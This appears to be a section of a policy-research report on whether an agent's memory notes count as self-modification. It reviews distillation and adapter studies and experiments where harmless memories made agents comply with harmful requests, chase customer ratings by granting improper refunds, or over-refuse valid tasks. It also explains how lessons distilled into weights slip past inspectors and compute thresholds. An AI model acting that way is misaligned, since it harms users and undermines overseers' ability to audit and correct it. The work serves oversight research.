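The objection about order doesn't apply to the equivalence theorem, because the theorem starts from the attention output for the actual context, in whatever order the text appears. However, the theorem doesn't meet Shen and colleagues' definition of equivalence, because its weight update depends on the query. Their definition requires a training method to produce a single set of weights from the examples, and those weights must give the same output as in-context learning for every query.

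### What models learn from context and from fine-tuning

If context and fine-tuning were interchangeable, a model would draw the same conclusions from the same facts either way. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, mainly on Gemini 1.5 Flash. They used invented facts so the model couldn't already know the answers.

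One set of facts described fictional celebrities, such as a film director called Daphne Barrington. In fine-tuning, her name always came before her description. When the model was then given the description and asked for the name, its accuracy was close to zero. With the same sentences in its context, it was nearly always right. A model fine-tuned on the sentence "Refunds above $500 need a second approval code" might similarly fail when asked which refunds need a second code.

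Context also worked much better when the model had to combine statements, for example to conclude from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" that all troff are yomp. The advantage was smaller in a larger set of 2,200 short articles about an invented hierarchy of animals and objects, and it almost disappeared for categories when the articles stated only one fact about them. In preliminary tests, context was also better for learning a made-up mathematical procedure, especially from few examples.

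Lampinen and colleagues closed most of the gap by having a model read the facts in its context and write out what followed from them, then adding these conclusions to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model then did about as well as the model with the facts in its context, and sometimes better. The weights could hold the conclusions, but fine-tuning on the original sentences alone hadn't put them there.

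Other comparisons favour fine-tuning more. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues argue in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (2023) that earlier studies made fine-tuning look weak partly because they compared models of different sizes. When they used the same models and the same number of examples for both methods, fine-tuned models could generalize well to unfamiliar kinds of data. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) taught models invented formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a grammar. Fine-tuning worked better than in-context learning on new strings from the same language. It also brought different models to a similar level, while in-context results varied widely between models.

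Differences between the tasks may explain some of the disagreement. A model with a fact in its context can reason from it when answering a question, which helps with reversals and deductions. Adjusting the weights many times may help more when a model has to learn the grammar of a language from examples.

Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, a preprint from October 2026, propose a common measure. They count how many bits a model saves when it encodes the right answers to new questions, compared with the same model before it received the data. A better prediction needs fewer bits. For both context and fine-tuning, the average saving is

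saving = information stored + prior repair − decoding loss

The first term is the information the memory contains about the answer. Prior repair is the benefit of learning what answers generally look like, such as their format, and even an uninformative context can provide it. Decoding loss is the information in the memory that the model fails to use or uses badly.

The formula covers both methods, but they don't always perform equally well. On two data tables, a model that read 128 rows in its context beat a conventional model trained on the same rows. A trained model predicted air pressure on aircraft wing sections better than an in-context model when given 128 example designs, but with 32 the in-context model did better in two of three runs. Most of these tests used models that don't process language, so the results may not carry over to agents that keep notes.

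In these studies, putting a lesson in the context was sometimes less effective than fine-tuning and sometimes more effective, so regulators can't assume that an agent with notes has learned less than a fine-tuned one.

### From equal output to equal legal treatment

Suppose a law forbids an AI system from changing its own weights. The refund agent saves its note, and when the next large refund arrives, the model produces exactly the output it would have produced with a tiny adapter in every block. A prosecutor might argue that the agent has used text to do what the law forbids.

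This argument would cover too much, because the theorem applies to everything in the context, including the customer's message and today's date. If matching the output of a weight change counted as self-modification, every message to a model would modify it, and a ban would forbid ordinary use. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues avoids this result because its limits apply to training runs, and the implicit update is never computed.

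The argument also covers only one response at a time, while a rule about modifying a system normally concerns how the system will behave from then on. An engineer who merges an adapter into the model changes its response to every later request, whether or not the request concerns refunds. The implicit update applies to only one token. To treat the two alike, a court would have to ignore how long the change lasts and how many requests it affects.

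An agent's memory makes both differences smaller. The implicit update vanishes, but the note stays in a file, so the agent's behaviour changes lastingly without any change to its weights. If a developer has the harness put the note in every context, it could also influence as many responses as an adapter does. A lawmaker who wants to restrict lasting changes therefore has a reason, independent of the theorem, to regulate memory stores.

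Capacity is a clearer difference. Chlon and Huang point out that a context memory can't supply more information than its window holds. If a window holds a million tokens of at most 17 bits each, its capacity is about 2 megabytes. A trillion weights of 16 bits each take up 2 terabytes, about a million times as much, although most of that space already contains what the model learned in training. The limit applies to each response and not to the memory store, which can be far larger than the window. An agent can use all the notes in a huge store over time, but it can't combine them all in one step as easily as a model can draw on its weights.

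Notes are also easier to undo, provided the model processes the remaining context from the beginning after a deletion. Chlon and Huang show that this leaves no trace of the deleted part. But transformers save intermediate results for text they have already read, and the results for later text contain information from earlier text. Hiding the deleted passage while keeping those results would leave some of its information in place. Similarly, if an agent with a memory store read the refund note and then wrote a longer note on handling complaints, deleting the first note might leave the $500 rule in the second. Some changes of weights, such as a detachable adapter, are easy to undo as well.

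The theorem gives better support to laws based on capability, because it shows that context can change a model's output without changing the weight file. This is another reason to audit harnesses as well as models, as Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues recommend.

A lawmaker has grounds to treat a note more leniently than fine-tuning because the two differ in persistence, reach and reversibility. Those grounds no longer apply once developers train the model on what its notes contain, which makes the change permanent.

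## Moving stored memories and skills into model weights

The most direct way to move a note into a model's weights is to fine-tune the model on the note's text. Lampinen and colleagues found that this can leave the model unable to use a fact it would have used easily if the text were in its context. Context distillation avoids much of this problem by training the model on answers it gave while the text was in its context. *Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) showed that the method works for instructions, examples and step-by-step reasoning.

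### Distilling the refund note

Ordinary distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In context distillation the two start out identical, and only their inputs differ. For the refund note, the procedure would have three steps:

1. A language model writes several hundred realistic customer requests.
2. The teacher answers each request with the note in its context.
3. The student receives the same requests without the note, and training adjusts its weights until its output probabilities are close to the teacher's.

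The quantity that training reduces, called the loss, is

L(θ′) = average over requests x of KL( p_θ(y | x, c) ‖ p_θ′(y | x) )

Here c is the note, x is a request and y is a possible response. The teacher's weights θ stay fixed, while the student's weights θ′ start as a copy of them and then change. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

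KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · ln( P(y) / Q(y) )

It is zero only when the two sets are the same.

Suppose a customer requests an $800 refund and the agent has two possible first actions. With the note, the teacher requests an approval code with probability 0.95 and calls the refund function with probability 0.05. Without it, the student starts at 0.10 and 0.90. The divergence is

0.95 · ln(0.95/0.10) + 0.05 · ln(0.05/0.90) ≈ 1.99

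If training moves the student to 0.90 and 0.10, the divergence drops to about 0.02. The student now usually asks for a code even without the note in its context. The teacher supplied the correct answers, so nobody had to write them, but if the note had been mistaken, the student would have learned the mistake just as faithfully.

The choice of practice requests matters. Snell and colleagues trained a student to perform four tasks, each identified only by a number, and then retrained it with the numbers swapped. When the practice inputs for each number came from a single task, the student learned to recognize the inputs and mostly ignored the number. It still scored 61 per cent on a task when given the wrong number, which should have made it do something else. Mixing the inputs reduced this to 16 per cent. Similarly, a student that practised only on large refunds might request a code for every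 refund, including the $80 ones.

Distillation kept most of the benefit of the text. On ten language tasks, scored by overlap with reference answers, the student without instructions rose from 9.0 before distillation to 34.7 after it. The teacher scored 43.4, but the student needed 11 times fewer tokens. Snell and colleagues also distilled several texts together whose combined length exceeded the context window. A developer could therefore move a memory store into the weights even if it were too long for the model to read at once.

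### Generating an adapter in one pass

Each new text normally requires its own training run. *Text-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with a hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs weights for another network. The hypernetwork reads a description of a task and produces an adapter for that task in a single pass. *PRISP* (2026) notes that this adapts the model without gradient-based fine-tuning.

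In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) extended the idea from task descriptions to whole documents. They used the distillation loss to train a hypernetwork H on many documents with practice questions, until a model with the adapter H(c) attached answered questions much as it would with document c in its context. H can then produce an adapter for a new document without further training.

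The table shows results on long documents for a small version of Google's Gemma 2. The middle column gives the model's score as a share of the score it gets when the document is in its context.

| Method | Relative score | Time per document |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation on the test question itself | 90% | 40 seconds |
| Distillation on 25 generated questions | 75% | 465 seconds |
| Distillation on 5 generated questions | 70% | 73 seconds |
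| Doc-to-LoRA | 86% | 0.2 seconds |

The first row is a best case, since a developer wouldn't know the question in advance. Charakorn and colleagues expect ordinary distillation to overtake their generator when given hundreds or thousands of practice questions, but it would take far longer. They suspect that their generator works as if every later question will be about the document, which could be a problem for a support agent that also handles other matters.

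An agent with access to a generator could turn its own note into an adapter in a fraction of a second, which weakens one of the practical differences between the two. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues defines training as a process that "optimizes" parameters. A finished generator calculates new parameters without optimizing them, so only building the generator clearly counts as training.

### Skills as text and as weights

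Several groups compared skills stored in a model's weights with the same or similar skills supplied as text. In *Skill-to-LoRA*, Zhang and Qi (2026) used 21 software engineering skills. For each skill, a language model read the SKILL.md file, invented requests that called for the skill and wrote answers that followed it. Zhang and Qi then trained a separate adapter on each skill's requests and answers, leaving the skill's own text out of the training data. Each adapter took up about 24 megabytes and had 0.022 per cent as many parameters as the 27-billion-parameter model.

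With the adapters, the agent completed 65 of 210 tasks, compared with 54 when it read the full skill text and 59 with no skill. The text made the agent worse, so it was a weak baseline, and the adapters' lead of six tasks over no skill could be chance. Some of the gain also had little to do with the particular skill. On a smaller set of tasks, the agent succeeded 46.7 per cent of the time with the right adapter, and 35.6 per cent with either the adapter for the least similar skill or the right skill text. However, a single adapter trained on several skills did worse than the separate adapters on all six skills compared, so the content of the skill mattered too.

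*LatentSkill* (2026) trains a generator to turn written skills into adapters, first on about 171,000 skill documents from GitHub and then on records of OpenAI's o3 model performing tasks. The paper tests the method mainly on ALFWorld, a text-based game of household chores such as heating a mug and putting it on a shelf. The adapters raised the success rate well above what the same skills achieved as text.

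The o3 records gave the generator an advantage over the text-reading agent, but they don't seem to explain the result. A model fine-tuned on the same records, with the skill text still in its context, succeeded only 53.6 per cent of the time in familiar rooms and 51.5 per cent in new ones. In all these tests the developers supplied the right skill, so the results don't include errors in choosing one.

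Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *SKILL0*, used reinforcement learning to change the model's behaviour while gradually withdrawing the skills. Training starts with every skill file in the context. At regular intervals, the system tests the model on matching tasks with and without each file and calculates

Δ = success with the file − success without it

The method keeps the files that still help, up to a limit that shrinks in stages to zero. With six files and three stages, for example, the limits would be 6, 3 and 0. In the last stage, the model must work without the files.

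| Experiment | Test | No skill | Skill as text | Skill in weights | Tokens saved compared with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Qi | Software tasks | 28.1% | 25.7% | 31.0% | 7% |
| *LatentSkill* | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | 43.6% | 52.9% | 74.3% | 64% |
| *LatentSkill* | ALFWorld, new rooms | 47.0% | 56.0% | 69.4% | 64% |
| Lu and colleagues, 3 billion weights | ALFWorld | 78.2% | 82.4% | 87.9% | 83% |
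| Lu and colleagues, 7 billion weights | ALFWorld | 81.2% | 89.9% | 89.8% | Not reported |
| Lu and colleagues, 7 billion weights | Questions that need a search | 40.1% | 47.1% | 44.4% | Not reported |

The savings are per step. In the rows for Lu and colleagues, even the model with no skill was trained on the tasks with reinforcement learning, which is why it starts so high.

Storing skills in weights had an advantage over reading them as text in the smaller of the two models, but not in the larger one. Even in the smaller model, the system that read skills as text was a simplified copy of an earlier one. The token saving comes only partly from moving skills into weights, because the system also converts its history and skills into compact images. Judging from similar models trained without skills, the images account for roughly a third of the saving.

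*SKILLC* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) improved on this kind of training. It compares attempts with and without a skill, and uses the result both to adjust the weights and to decide which files to withdraw. With no skill text in use, it beat the strongest earlier method of this kind by 5.5 per cent on ALFWorld and 4.4 per cent on WebShop, a simulated online shop.

These experiments show that weights can replace skill text at a lower running cost, and sometimes with better results. But Zhang and Qi expect adapters to lose rare cases and unusual details, and think text may still be better for skills that depend on specific code examples.

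### Skills the model has but can't call up

An agent that keeps learning must add new skills without losing old ones. In *When Skills Remain but Access Fails*, Qiu, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 100 skills in five groups, one group at a time. The model had to turn a user's request into a complete plan of tool calls, and a plan counted only if all of it was correct.

The researchers followed the second group, language and speech skills, as training moved on to the third. The model soon failed all 408 test requests for the older skills. But when the researchers added the name of the right skill to each request, the model could often still produce the correct plan.

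| Training method | Success just after learning | Steps until success fell to zero | Success with the skill named, at that point | Success with the skill named, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 77.5% | 8 | 77.0% | 58.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 84.3% | 6 | 84.1% | 57.6% |
| The method of Lu and colleagues | 84.1% | 10 | 77.7% | 0% |

The skill's name gives away part of the answer, because the plan must include that name. To check how much this helped, Qiu and colleagues gave the names to a model that had never learned the skills. It picked the right skill 93 per cent of the time but never produced a fully correct plan. The trained model must therefore have kept some of what it had learned, though further training then damaged that as well.

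To fix this, they trained a separate adapter for each group, froze it, and had a small text classifier choose which adapter to load. This model averaged 66 per cent over all five groups, close to the 68 per cent of a model that continued to be trained on old examples. The setup closely resembles a skill library, with adapters in place of files and a classifier in place of the search.

### Recovering the text from an adapter

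Moving a lesson into weights would matter less if inspectors could turn an adapter back into readable text. In *From LoRA to Language*, Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct the original skill document from an adapter and its frozen model. Their success depended on how the adapter was made.

| How the adapter was made | Share of the original's instructions recovered |
|---|---|
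| By training it to recite the document | 90–93% |
| By a generator that reads the document | 39–44% |
| By context distillation | 1–2% |

These figures come from a small additional adapter that the researchers trained to make the adapted model write out its skill. For the top row, they used fairly large adapters (rank r = 64), and the recovered documents restored 85 to 91 per cent of the improvement that the original text had given on test tasks. With adapters from the generator, 39 per cent of the recovered text had no support in the original document.

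A program that examined only the weights could match all 37 test adapters to the right document among 237 candidates, but the researchers recovered little when they tried to translate the weights directly into text. To recover more, they had to attach the adapter to its model and run both.

Context distillation is the hardest case for an inspector and the most likely in practice, because a developer would use it to move the refund note into weights. The adapter learns from answers and never has to reproduce the note. On the test tasks, distilled adapters provided 47 to 58 per cent of the original text's benefit, although the recovery method could extract almost none of that text.

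For these adapters, Swadha and colleagues had an AI agent compare runs of the model with and without the adapter, then write a new skill. On ALFWorld, the model succeeded in about 25 per cent of games without the adapter and 81 per cent with it. A skill written in one session raised the model without the adapter to 58 per cent. A skill from a stronger agent that received feedback on its drafts raised it to 65 per cent, but one from an agent with the same feedback and no adapter raised it to 67 per cent. The agent could apparently work out how to do household chores without the adapter, so an effective skill does not prove that its content came from the adapter.

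The adapter was more informative when it contained something nobody could guess. The researchers trained two adapters to insert a pointless step into the game, such as checking the inventory just before the winning move. The agent stated the correct hidden rule in 10 of 12 sessions and never stated the wrong one. The shop's $500 rule is equally arbitrary, so an inspector might find it by comparing the two models on a range of refunds. But the inspector would need the original model and would have to think of testing refunds.

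A merged adapter may still be recoverable, since subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives the change. But after a training run on thousands of notes, that change would mix all the lessons together, whereas Swadha and colleagues tested adapters for one skill or task at a time.

### How an exemption for text could feed a training run

Suppose a law exempts notes and scripts because they leave the weights unchanged. A company's support agents lawfully save lessons for a year. The company then distils all of these lessons into its next model and installs it in the agents, which begin to write better notes. Snell and colleagues describe a variant of distillation in which each student becomes the next teacher, so the cycle could repeat.

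Neither saving notes nor training on them clearly breaks the bans that other groups have proposed. Saving notes isn't training, and people choose the data and start the training run, so the system hasn't improved itself autonomously. The run may also be too small to attract attention. The 171,000 documents behind *LatentSkill* contain about 300 million tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, training a trillion-weight model on all of them once would take about 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP. Five passes would stay below the 10^22 FLOP at which the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues begins to require approval.

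Lawmakers could interrupt the cycle when an agent stores a lesson, when a developer trains on what agents have written, or when a company releases the next model.

A limit on what agents may save would apply at storage, before anyone could copy the text and while each lesson is still a separate piece of text that a person can read and delete. Control is difficult after that, because anyone who has a skill document can distil it or pass it through a generator. The GitHub documents show how easily a developer can collect such files in bulk.

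A strict limit on the text agents store would apply to every agent that remembers an approval code, in order to prevent a training run that most companies will never carry out. It might not prevent that run either, because developers can train on plain records of what agents did, as *LatentSkill* did with o3's. An agent without notes still leaves such records, and companies need them to investigate mistakes. The limit could even encourage companies to move lessons sooner into weights, where inspectors would have more trouble reading them.

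A ban on self-modifying AI could apply only when a model is trained on data written by agents, which would leave ordinary memory alone. At that point, a lesson is no longer readable and is hard to remove, because deleting the note doesn't delete what the model learned from it. Far fewer organizations train models than use agents with notes, and inspectors could examine the training data, which developers have to assemble anyway.

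It is hard to define which training data a ban should cover. A ban on training with agents' notes would miss distillation, which trains on answers and can leave out the notes. Zhang and Qi never trained on a skill's text, and Lu and colleagues trained on the model's own attempts. A ban on training with anything an AI had written would cover both methods, but also harmless work such as distilling a manual written by a shop's staff. The origin of the lesson matters more than who wrote the training examples, and a regulator could trace that origin only if the developer kept records linking each example to the notes behind it.

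The rule would also need to cover generators. It could refer to any process that creates or changes parameters based on what agents have learned, rather than to training.

A ban could apply when a developer releases its next model. Releases are rare and visible, and developers already have models tested before release. A test of the finished model would cover lessons however they reached the weights, and developers would not have to prove where every training example came from. Lessons that make no difference to what the model can do would not count.

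An adapter that an agent generates during its work, however, has no release date. A company can also use a new model internally for months before releasing it, and the sponsors of the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act are concerned about such use. Tests can also miss skills that a model has. A tester who sent Qiu and colleagues' model ordinary requests at the wrong moment would have recorded zero for skills that it could still use most of the time once someone named them. If distilled adapters are a guide, reading the weights wouldn't have helped much either.

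The training stage is the best place for the main restriction on accumulating lessons, because it separates an agent that keeps notes from a developer who builds a new model out of them. The restriction would work better with a duty to keep a copy of the notes and skills used in each training run. Testers examining the new model could then name every skill that went into it without reconstructing the text from its weights.

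## What reading a memory store reveals about an agent's behaviour

The best argument for leaving agents' notes out of a ban on self-modification is that people can inspect them. A supervisor at the shop can open the memory store, find the line about approval codes and check it against company policy. She can compare the store with last week's copy to see every entry the agent has added. She can also correct a wrong amount, delete a line or restore the old copy. Engineers already do all this with code, so it works for scripts too. Little of this is possible with weights. Comparing two versions of a model gives a long list of changed numbers, and Swadha and colleagues could recover almost none of the text that an adapter was distilled from.

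*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proposes making this kind of access a legal requirement. The paper examines 22 agent systems and identifies six interface features that regulators could require, including a memory that users can inspect and edit. Users should be able to change, delete and add entries, and developers should not bury the controls in a settings menu. Precedents include laws that require a one-click unsubscribe button in marketing emails. Feng and colleagues mainly want to protect privacy and let users correct an agent's false conclusions about them.

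Exempting an agent's memory store from a ban on self-modification because people can read it assumes that readers can tell from the entries how the agent will behave. This is true only if agents act on what their entries contain, and if a store with nothing objectionable in it leads to acceptable behaviour. Recent experiments cast doubt on both assumptions.

### Whether agents follow what they have stored

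Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, tested 13 models with four memory systems, keeping the weights frozen. They distinguish raw experience, a step-by-step record of an earlier task, from condensed experience, a short lesson drawn from such records. For the refund agent, the log of the March case is raw and the note about approval codes is condensed. They call an agent faithful to its experience if changing the experience changes what the agent does.

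The researchers altered the retrieved entries before the model read them and compared the success rates. They also tried leaving the entries out altogether.

| Change | Applied to | What the model received |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Both kinds | The heading that introduces the experience, with nothing below it |
| Irrelevant | Both kinds | A record or lesson about something else |
| Shuffle | Raw records | The same steps in random order |
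| Corrupt | Condensed lessons | The lesson with some words replaced by error marks |
| Filler | Condensed lessons | Strings of symbols, such as asterisks |

Agents depended heavily on raw records. In a multi-agent system, GPT-5.2 succeeded at 75.4 per cent of household tasks in ALFWorld, but at 47.0 per cent when the steps in the agents' own past records were out of order. With Qwen3-235B, irrelevant records cut the success rate from 78.4 to 47.8 per cent. The rate was still 77.6 per cent when symbols replaced the condensed lessons.

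The raw records might have drawn attention away from the lessons, so Zhao and colleagues also tested ReasoningBank, a memory system that stores only lessons. Its agent carries out tasks on four kinds of simulated website, and removing the lessons lowered its success rate on all of them. But replacing them with damaged lessons, irrelevant lessons or plain symbols hardly lowered the success rate, and sometimes raised it. The agent may have benefited from having a block of advice in its context, whatever the advice was. Someone who read the store to find out why the agent had improved would probably have drawn the wrong conclusion.

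The researchers suggest three causes. Many lessons are vague, such as advice to refine a search that returns unrelated results, which a capable model would do anyway. Models also seem to give more weight to the current task than to retrieved experience. Finally, some tasks don't require experience. On one set of 100 factual questions, Qwen3-32B scored 62 with its experience intact and between 63 and 65 with every altered version.

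When a vague lesson did affect an agent, it could do harm. In one case, a customer wanted a list of chargers made by Anker. The agent typed the name into the search box, apparently without submitting the search, and saw unrelated products. It then applied a lesson about handling searches that find nothing and reported that there were no such chargers. Without any lessons, the agent pressed Enter and found several. The lesson contained no errors, so a reviewer would have had no reason to delete it.

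These results apply less clearly to the refund note. The researchers' printed example of a corrupted lesson contains visible error marks, and most of its advice is still legible. They did not show that an agent would ignore a fluent but false lesson, such as one that gave the limit as $5,000 instead of $500. Outdated notes did change what agents did in tests by Xu and colleagues, as did short instructions in tests by Cheng and colleagues. An entry probably has more influence when it contains a specific fact that the model couldn't guess. The scores may also miss some effects, because an agent that reaches the same result by a different route still counts as a success.

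A supervisor can therefore be fairly confident about how a note on approval codes will affect the agent, but not about how a note such as "Check the customer's story carefully" will. Likewise, if she adds a general warning to the store, the agent may behave exactly as before. But deleting personal information protects the customer whether or not the agent ever used it.

### Safety after ordinary work

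In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested the other assumption, that a store without harmful entries is safe, on a coding agent with a frozen model, Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked through ordinary software problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies that had helped. The researchers then sent it requests for harmful code, with and without those strategies in its context.

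The agent refused 99.4 per cent of the requests without them and 54.4 per cent with them, although it had learned only about fixing bugs. The attack success rate, the share of requests for which it produced the harmful code, rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. In the remaining quarter of cases with them, it neither refused nor succeeded.

That result concerns one model, but *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports smaller effects in the same direction in all seven models tested. The agents built up memory from harmless tasks on websites or in a simulated household and then received harmful requests. The table gives attack success rates on BrowserART, a set of harmful tasks for agents that use a web browser. For the last column, the researchers replaced the retrieved entries with an equal length of additional general instructions, to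 check whether context length caused the effect.

| Model | No memory | With memory | Longer instructions, no memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Length explains almost none of the increase, but GPT-4o did become less safe as the system retrieved more memory entries for each step, even though each entry was harmless. Safety typically fell early and didn't recover, even in runs of about 800 steps.

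Some of the unsafe outcomes that memory causes come from a gain in ability. The researchers read through cases where memory had turned a safe outcome into an unsafe one. In the household tests, 18 to 39 per cent of these cases, depending on the model, arose mainly because the agent had learned the right output format from its notes and could then complete a harmful task it would otherwise have failed. A regulator would still want to know about such cases, but they don't show that the agent had become more willing to do harm.

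Memory does not always make agents less safe. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source harness in which a text file called SOUL holds an agent's core instructions, and some agents rewrote theirs. The researchers gave one of the rewritten files to four models and tested each against 30 attacks that hid malicious instructions in web pages. The share of successful attacks fell for every model, from 53 to 33 per cent in the largest case and by a single attack in the two smallest. The agents may have become more careful because posts about security were unusually common on the network, which suggests that an agent's safety depends partly on what its experience happens to be about.

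### How harmless entries add up

The notes an agent keeps from completed tasks are mostly about how to get things done and contain hardly anything about when to stop. Zhao and colleagues think this explains the drift in their safety study, since each extra note makes action seem a little more normal. For example, a stored note on lighting a stove is harmless, but the same steps are dangerous if the next request is to set fire to a curtain.

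A store can also mislead when the saved cases are unrepresentative. Suppose the shop's agent handles 100 disputes, granting 40 refunds and refusing 60. Customers give top marks to 90 per cent of the refunds and 20 per cent of the refusals. If the harness saves only the cases with top marks, the store will contain 36 refunds and 12 refusals. Refunds make up three-quarters of the saved cases, although the agent granted them in two-fifths of the disputes. If the harness picks three entries at random, the chance that all three are refunds is about 41 per cent, compared with 6 per cent if it had saved everything. A reviewer would find that all 48 entries are accurate but couldn't tell from them that 52 cases are missing.

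Shao and colleagues observed this kind of drift in a simulated service agent that kept records of its cases and the customers' ratings. They gave it ten test requests after every ten rounds of work. Its safety was stable at first but collapsed at round 60. The logs showed that the agent had granted one unreasonable refund request after round 50, received a high rating and begun to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings.

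This example partly supports the case for inspection. The researchers could trace the change to a particular event because the agent kept readable records. When they studied models that train themselves, they saw safety decline gradually, with no single step causing it. But they found the refund in the logs only after tests had revealed a problem. A reviewer who read the same entry in round 55 would have seen a satisfied customer and no sign of a problem.

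In a larger test, the researchers wrote 40 sets of past cases themselves, covering sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each set, an action that had earned good ratings was wrong for the new request. For example, a medical agent whose soothing replies had been rated highly told a person with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Across the models, an average of 71.8 per cent of responses were unsafe, compared with none without the memory.

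Liu and colleagues repeated the test with 11 newer models. In customer service, ten of the models gave unsafe responses in 90 to 100 per cent of cases with the memory, after giving almost none without it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe responses in any of the four fields. GPT-5.2 was unsafe in every service case and in no finance case. With only ten cases per field, these percentages are rough, but the contrast between models is too large to be chance. The entries were identical for all 11 models, so someone judging the agents by their stores could not have distinguished the safe ones from the unsafe ones.

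### Entries that pass review one at a time

*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) contains memory stores whose misleading entries are hard to notice. Each of its 108 questions, on subjects such as health, finance and food safety, has its own mixture of correct and misleading entries. The misleading entries are mostly true, but they may leave out a warning, move a threshold slightly or turn one good outcome into a general rule. In one example, a user reports that coffee relieved a headache, and similar reports follow. The agent eventually recommends large amounts of coffee to someone else.

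Sometimes the problem comes from several entries together rather than from any single one. Correct information may be spread across entries, so that a reader has to combine them to see the danger. Or several entries may repeat the same bad advice, making it look like a consensus.

The researchers also tested three of the models without memory. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to 27 per cent of the first-round questions without the store and 67 per cent with it, and Qwen3-32B to 51 and 85 per cent. The agents had not written the initial entries themselves, so the experiment shows how models respond to a biased store but not how often one develops. On further tasks that used software tools, the two models tested both with and without memory did about as badly without it, so those failures reveal little about memory.

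The researchers continued for three rounds and added each answer to the store. In one version, a simulated user praised risky shortcuts and complained about cautious answers. Gemini's rate of unsafe answers rose from 66 to 80 per cent with this feedback and fell from 67 to 55 per cent without it. A store can therefore get worse through ordinary use if the people who rate the agent reward risky shortcuts.

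### Do the contents matter or not?

The two studies by largely the same group seem to contradict each other. In the faithfulness study, changing the content of condensed lessons had little effect, but in the safety study, the researchers conclude that content drives the harm. Both studies used integrated gradients on Qwen3-32B to estimate how much each part of the context contributes to the output. The contribution of the lessons was low in the faithfulness study and high in the safety study.

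Differences in set-up may explain this. The faithfulness study tested lessons that shared the context with complete records of earlier tasks, which the safety study didn't include. The safety study replaced the notes with longer instructions, which shows that notes have an effect that other text of the same length does not. But it didn't replace them with irrelevant notes or with symbols under the same heading, as the faithfulness study did. Both findings could be true if models respond more to the general impression of a list of past successes than to the content of each item.

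Researchers could find out whether the content of the notes makes agents less safe by repeating the safety tests with irrelevant notes. If the agents became just as unsafe, a reviewer would learn little by studying individual entries. If they stayed safe, reading the notes closely would be more worthwhile, though the reviewer would still have to judge their combined effect on a particular model.

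### Remedies

Most remedies researchers have tried are extra instructions. Shao and colleagues told the agent that its memories were for reference only and that it had to make its own decision. The table shows the share of unsafe responses before and after each remedy. Liu and colleagues' figures are averages over 11 models, and Xie and colleagues' are first-round averages over nine.

| Remedy | Test | Before | After |
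|---|---|---|---|
| "For reference only" (Shao and colleagues) | Harmful code | 21% | 13% |
| "For reference only" (Shao and colleagues) | Copying well-rated past cases | 72% | 51% |
| Safety instruction (Liu and colleagues) | Copying past cases in sales | 81% | 54% |
| Safety instruction (Liu and colleagues) | Copying past cases in customer service | 89% | 80% |
| Safety guidelines (Xie and colleagues) | Misleading entries | 76% | 56% |
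| Guidelines, web search and a tool to correct entries (Xie and colleagues) | Misleading entries | 76% | 38% |

The instruction's effect varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. In sales, it cut Gemini 3 Pro's rate from 90 per cent to zero, but Kimi K2's rose from 80 to 100 per cent. A regulator could not require a standard warning and assume it would work.

Letting the agent correct its own entries worked best. The agent could rewrite a misleading entry before answering, and the correction stayed in the store. This remedy also makes the most use of readable memory, since the agent has to find the faulty text. But the agents could also search the web, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from correcting the store. Gemini's rate fell to 19 per cent, below its 27 per cent without any memory, which suggests that correcting bad entries wasn't the only benefit. Most models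 also became worse at spotting misleading entries as the rounds went on.

Zhao and colleagues varied the mix of experience in the store by having agents attempt 50 harmful tasks along with the harmless ones and controlling which attempts were saved. Records of refusals largely prevented the decline in safety, even when the store also held records of harmful tasks the agent had completed. However, agents with refusals in memory also completed fewer ordinary tasks, apparently because they refused too much. If a shop saved its agent's refusals to keep it honest, the agent might also turn away customers with valid claims.

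### How much a reviewer can read

These experiments didn't measure how many entries a person can review, but arithmetic suggests a limit. If the shop's agent handles 200 cases a day and saves one note for each, it will produce 73,000 notes in a year. At ten seconds per note, reading them would take about 200 hours. That is feasible for one agent, but reviewing a thousand such agents would take about 200,000 hours.

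Checking combinations of entries is much harder than checking entries one by one. In the safety study by Zhao and colleagues, agents retrieved three entries at each step. A store of only 1,000 entries contains about 166 million possible sets of three. Most would never appear together, because the search selects entries that resemble the current task, but the rest would still be far too many for anyone to read. Feng and colleagues similarly warn that displays of an agent's reasoning and actions can overwhelm users with too much detail.

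A reviewer with limited time would naturally read the condensed lessons, which are short but reveal the least about the agent's behaviour. The faithfulness study suggests that the wording of these lessons often has little influence on what agents do. Agents rely far more on raw records, which can run to dozens of steps each.

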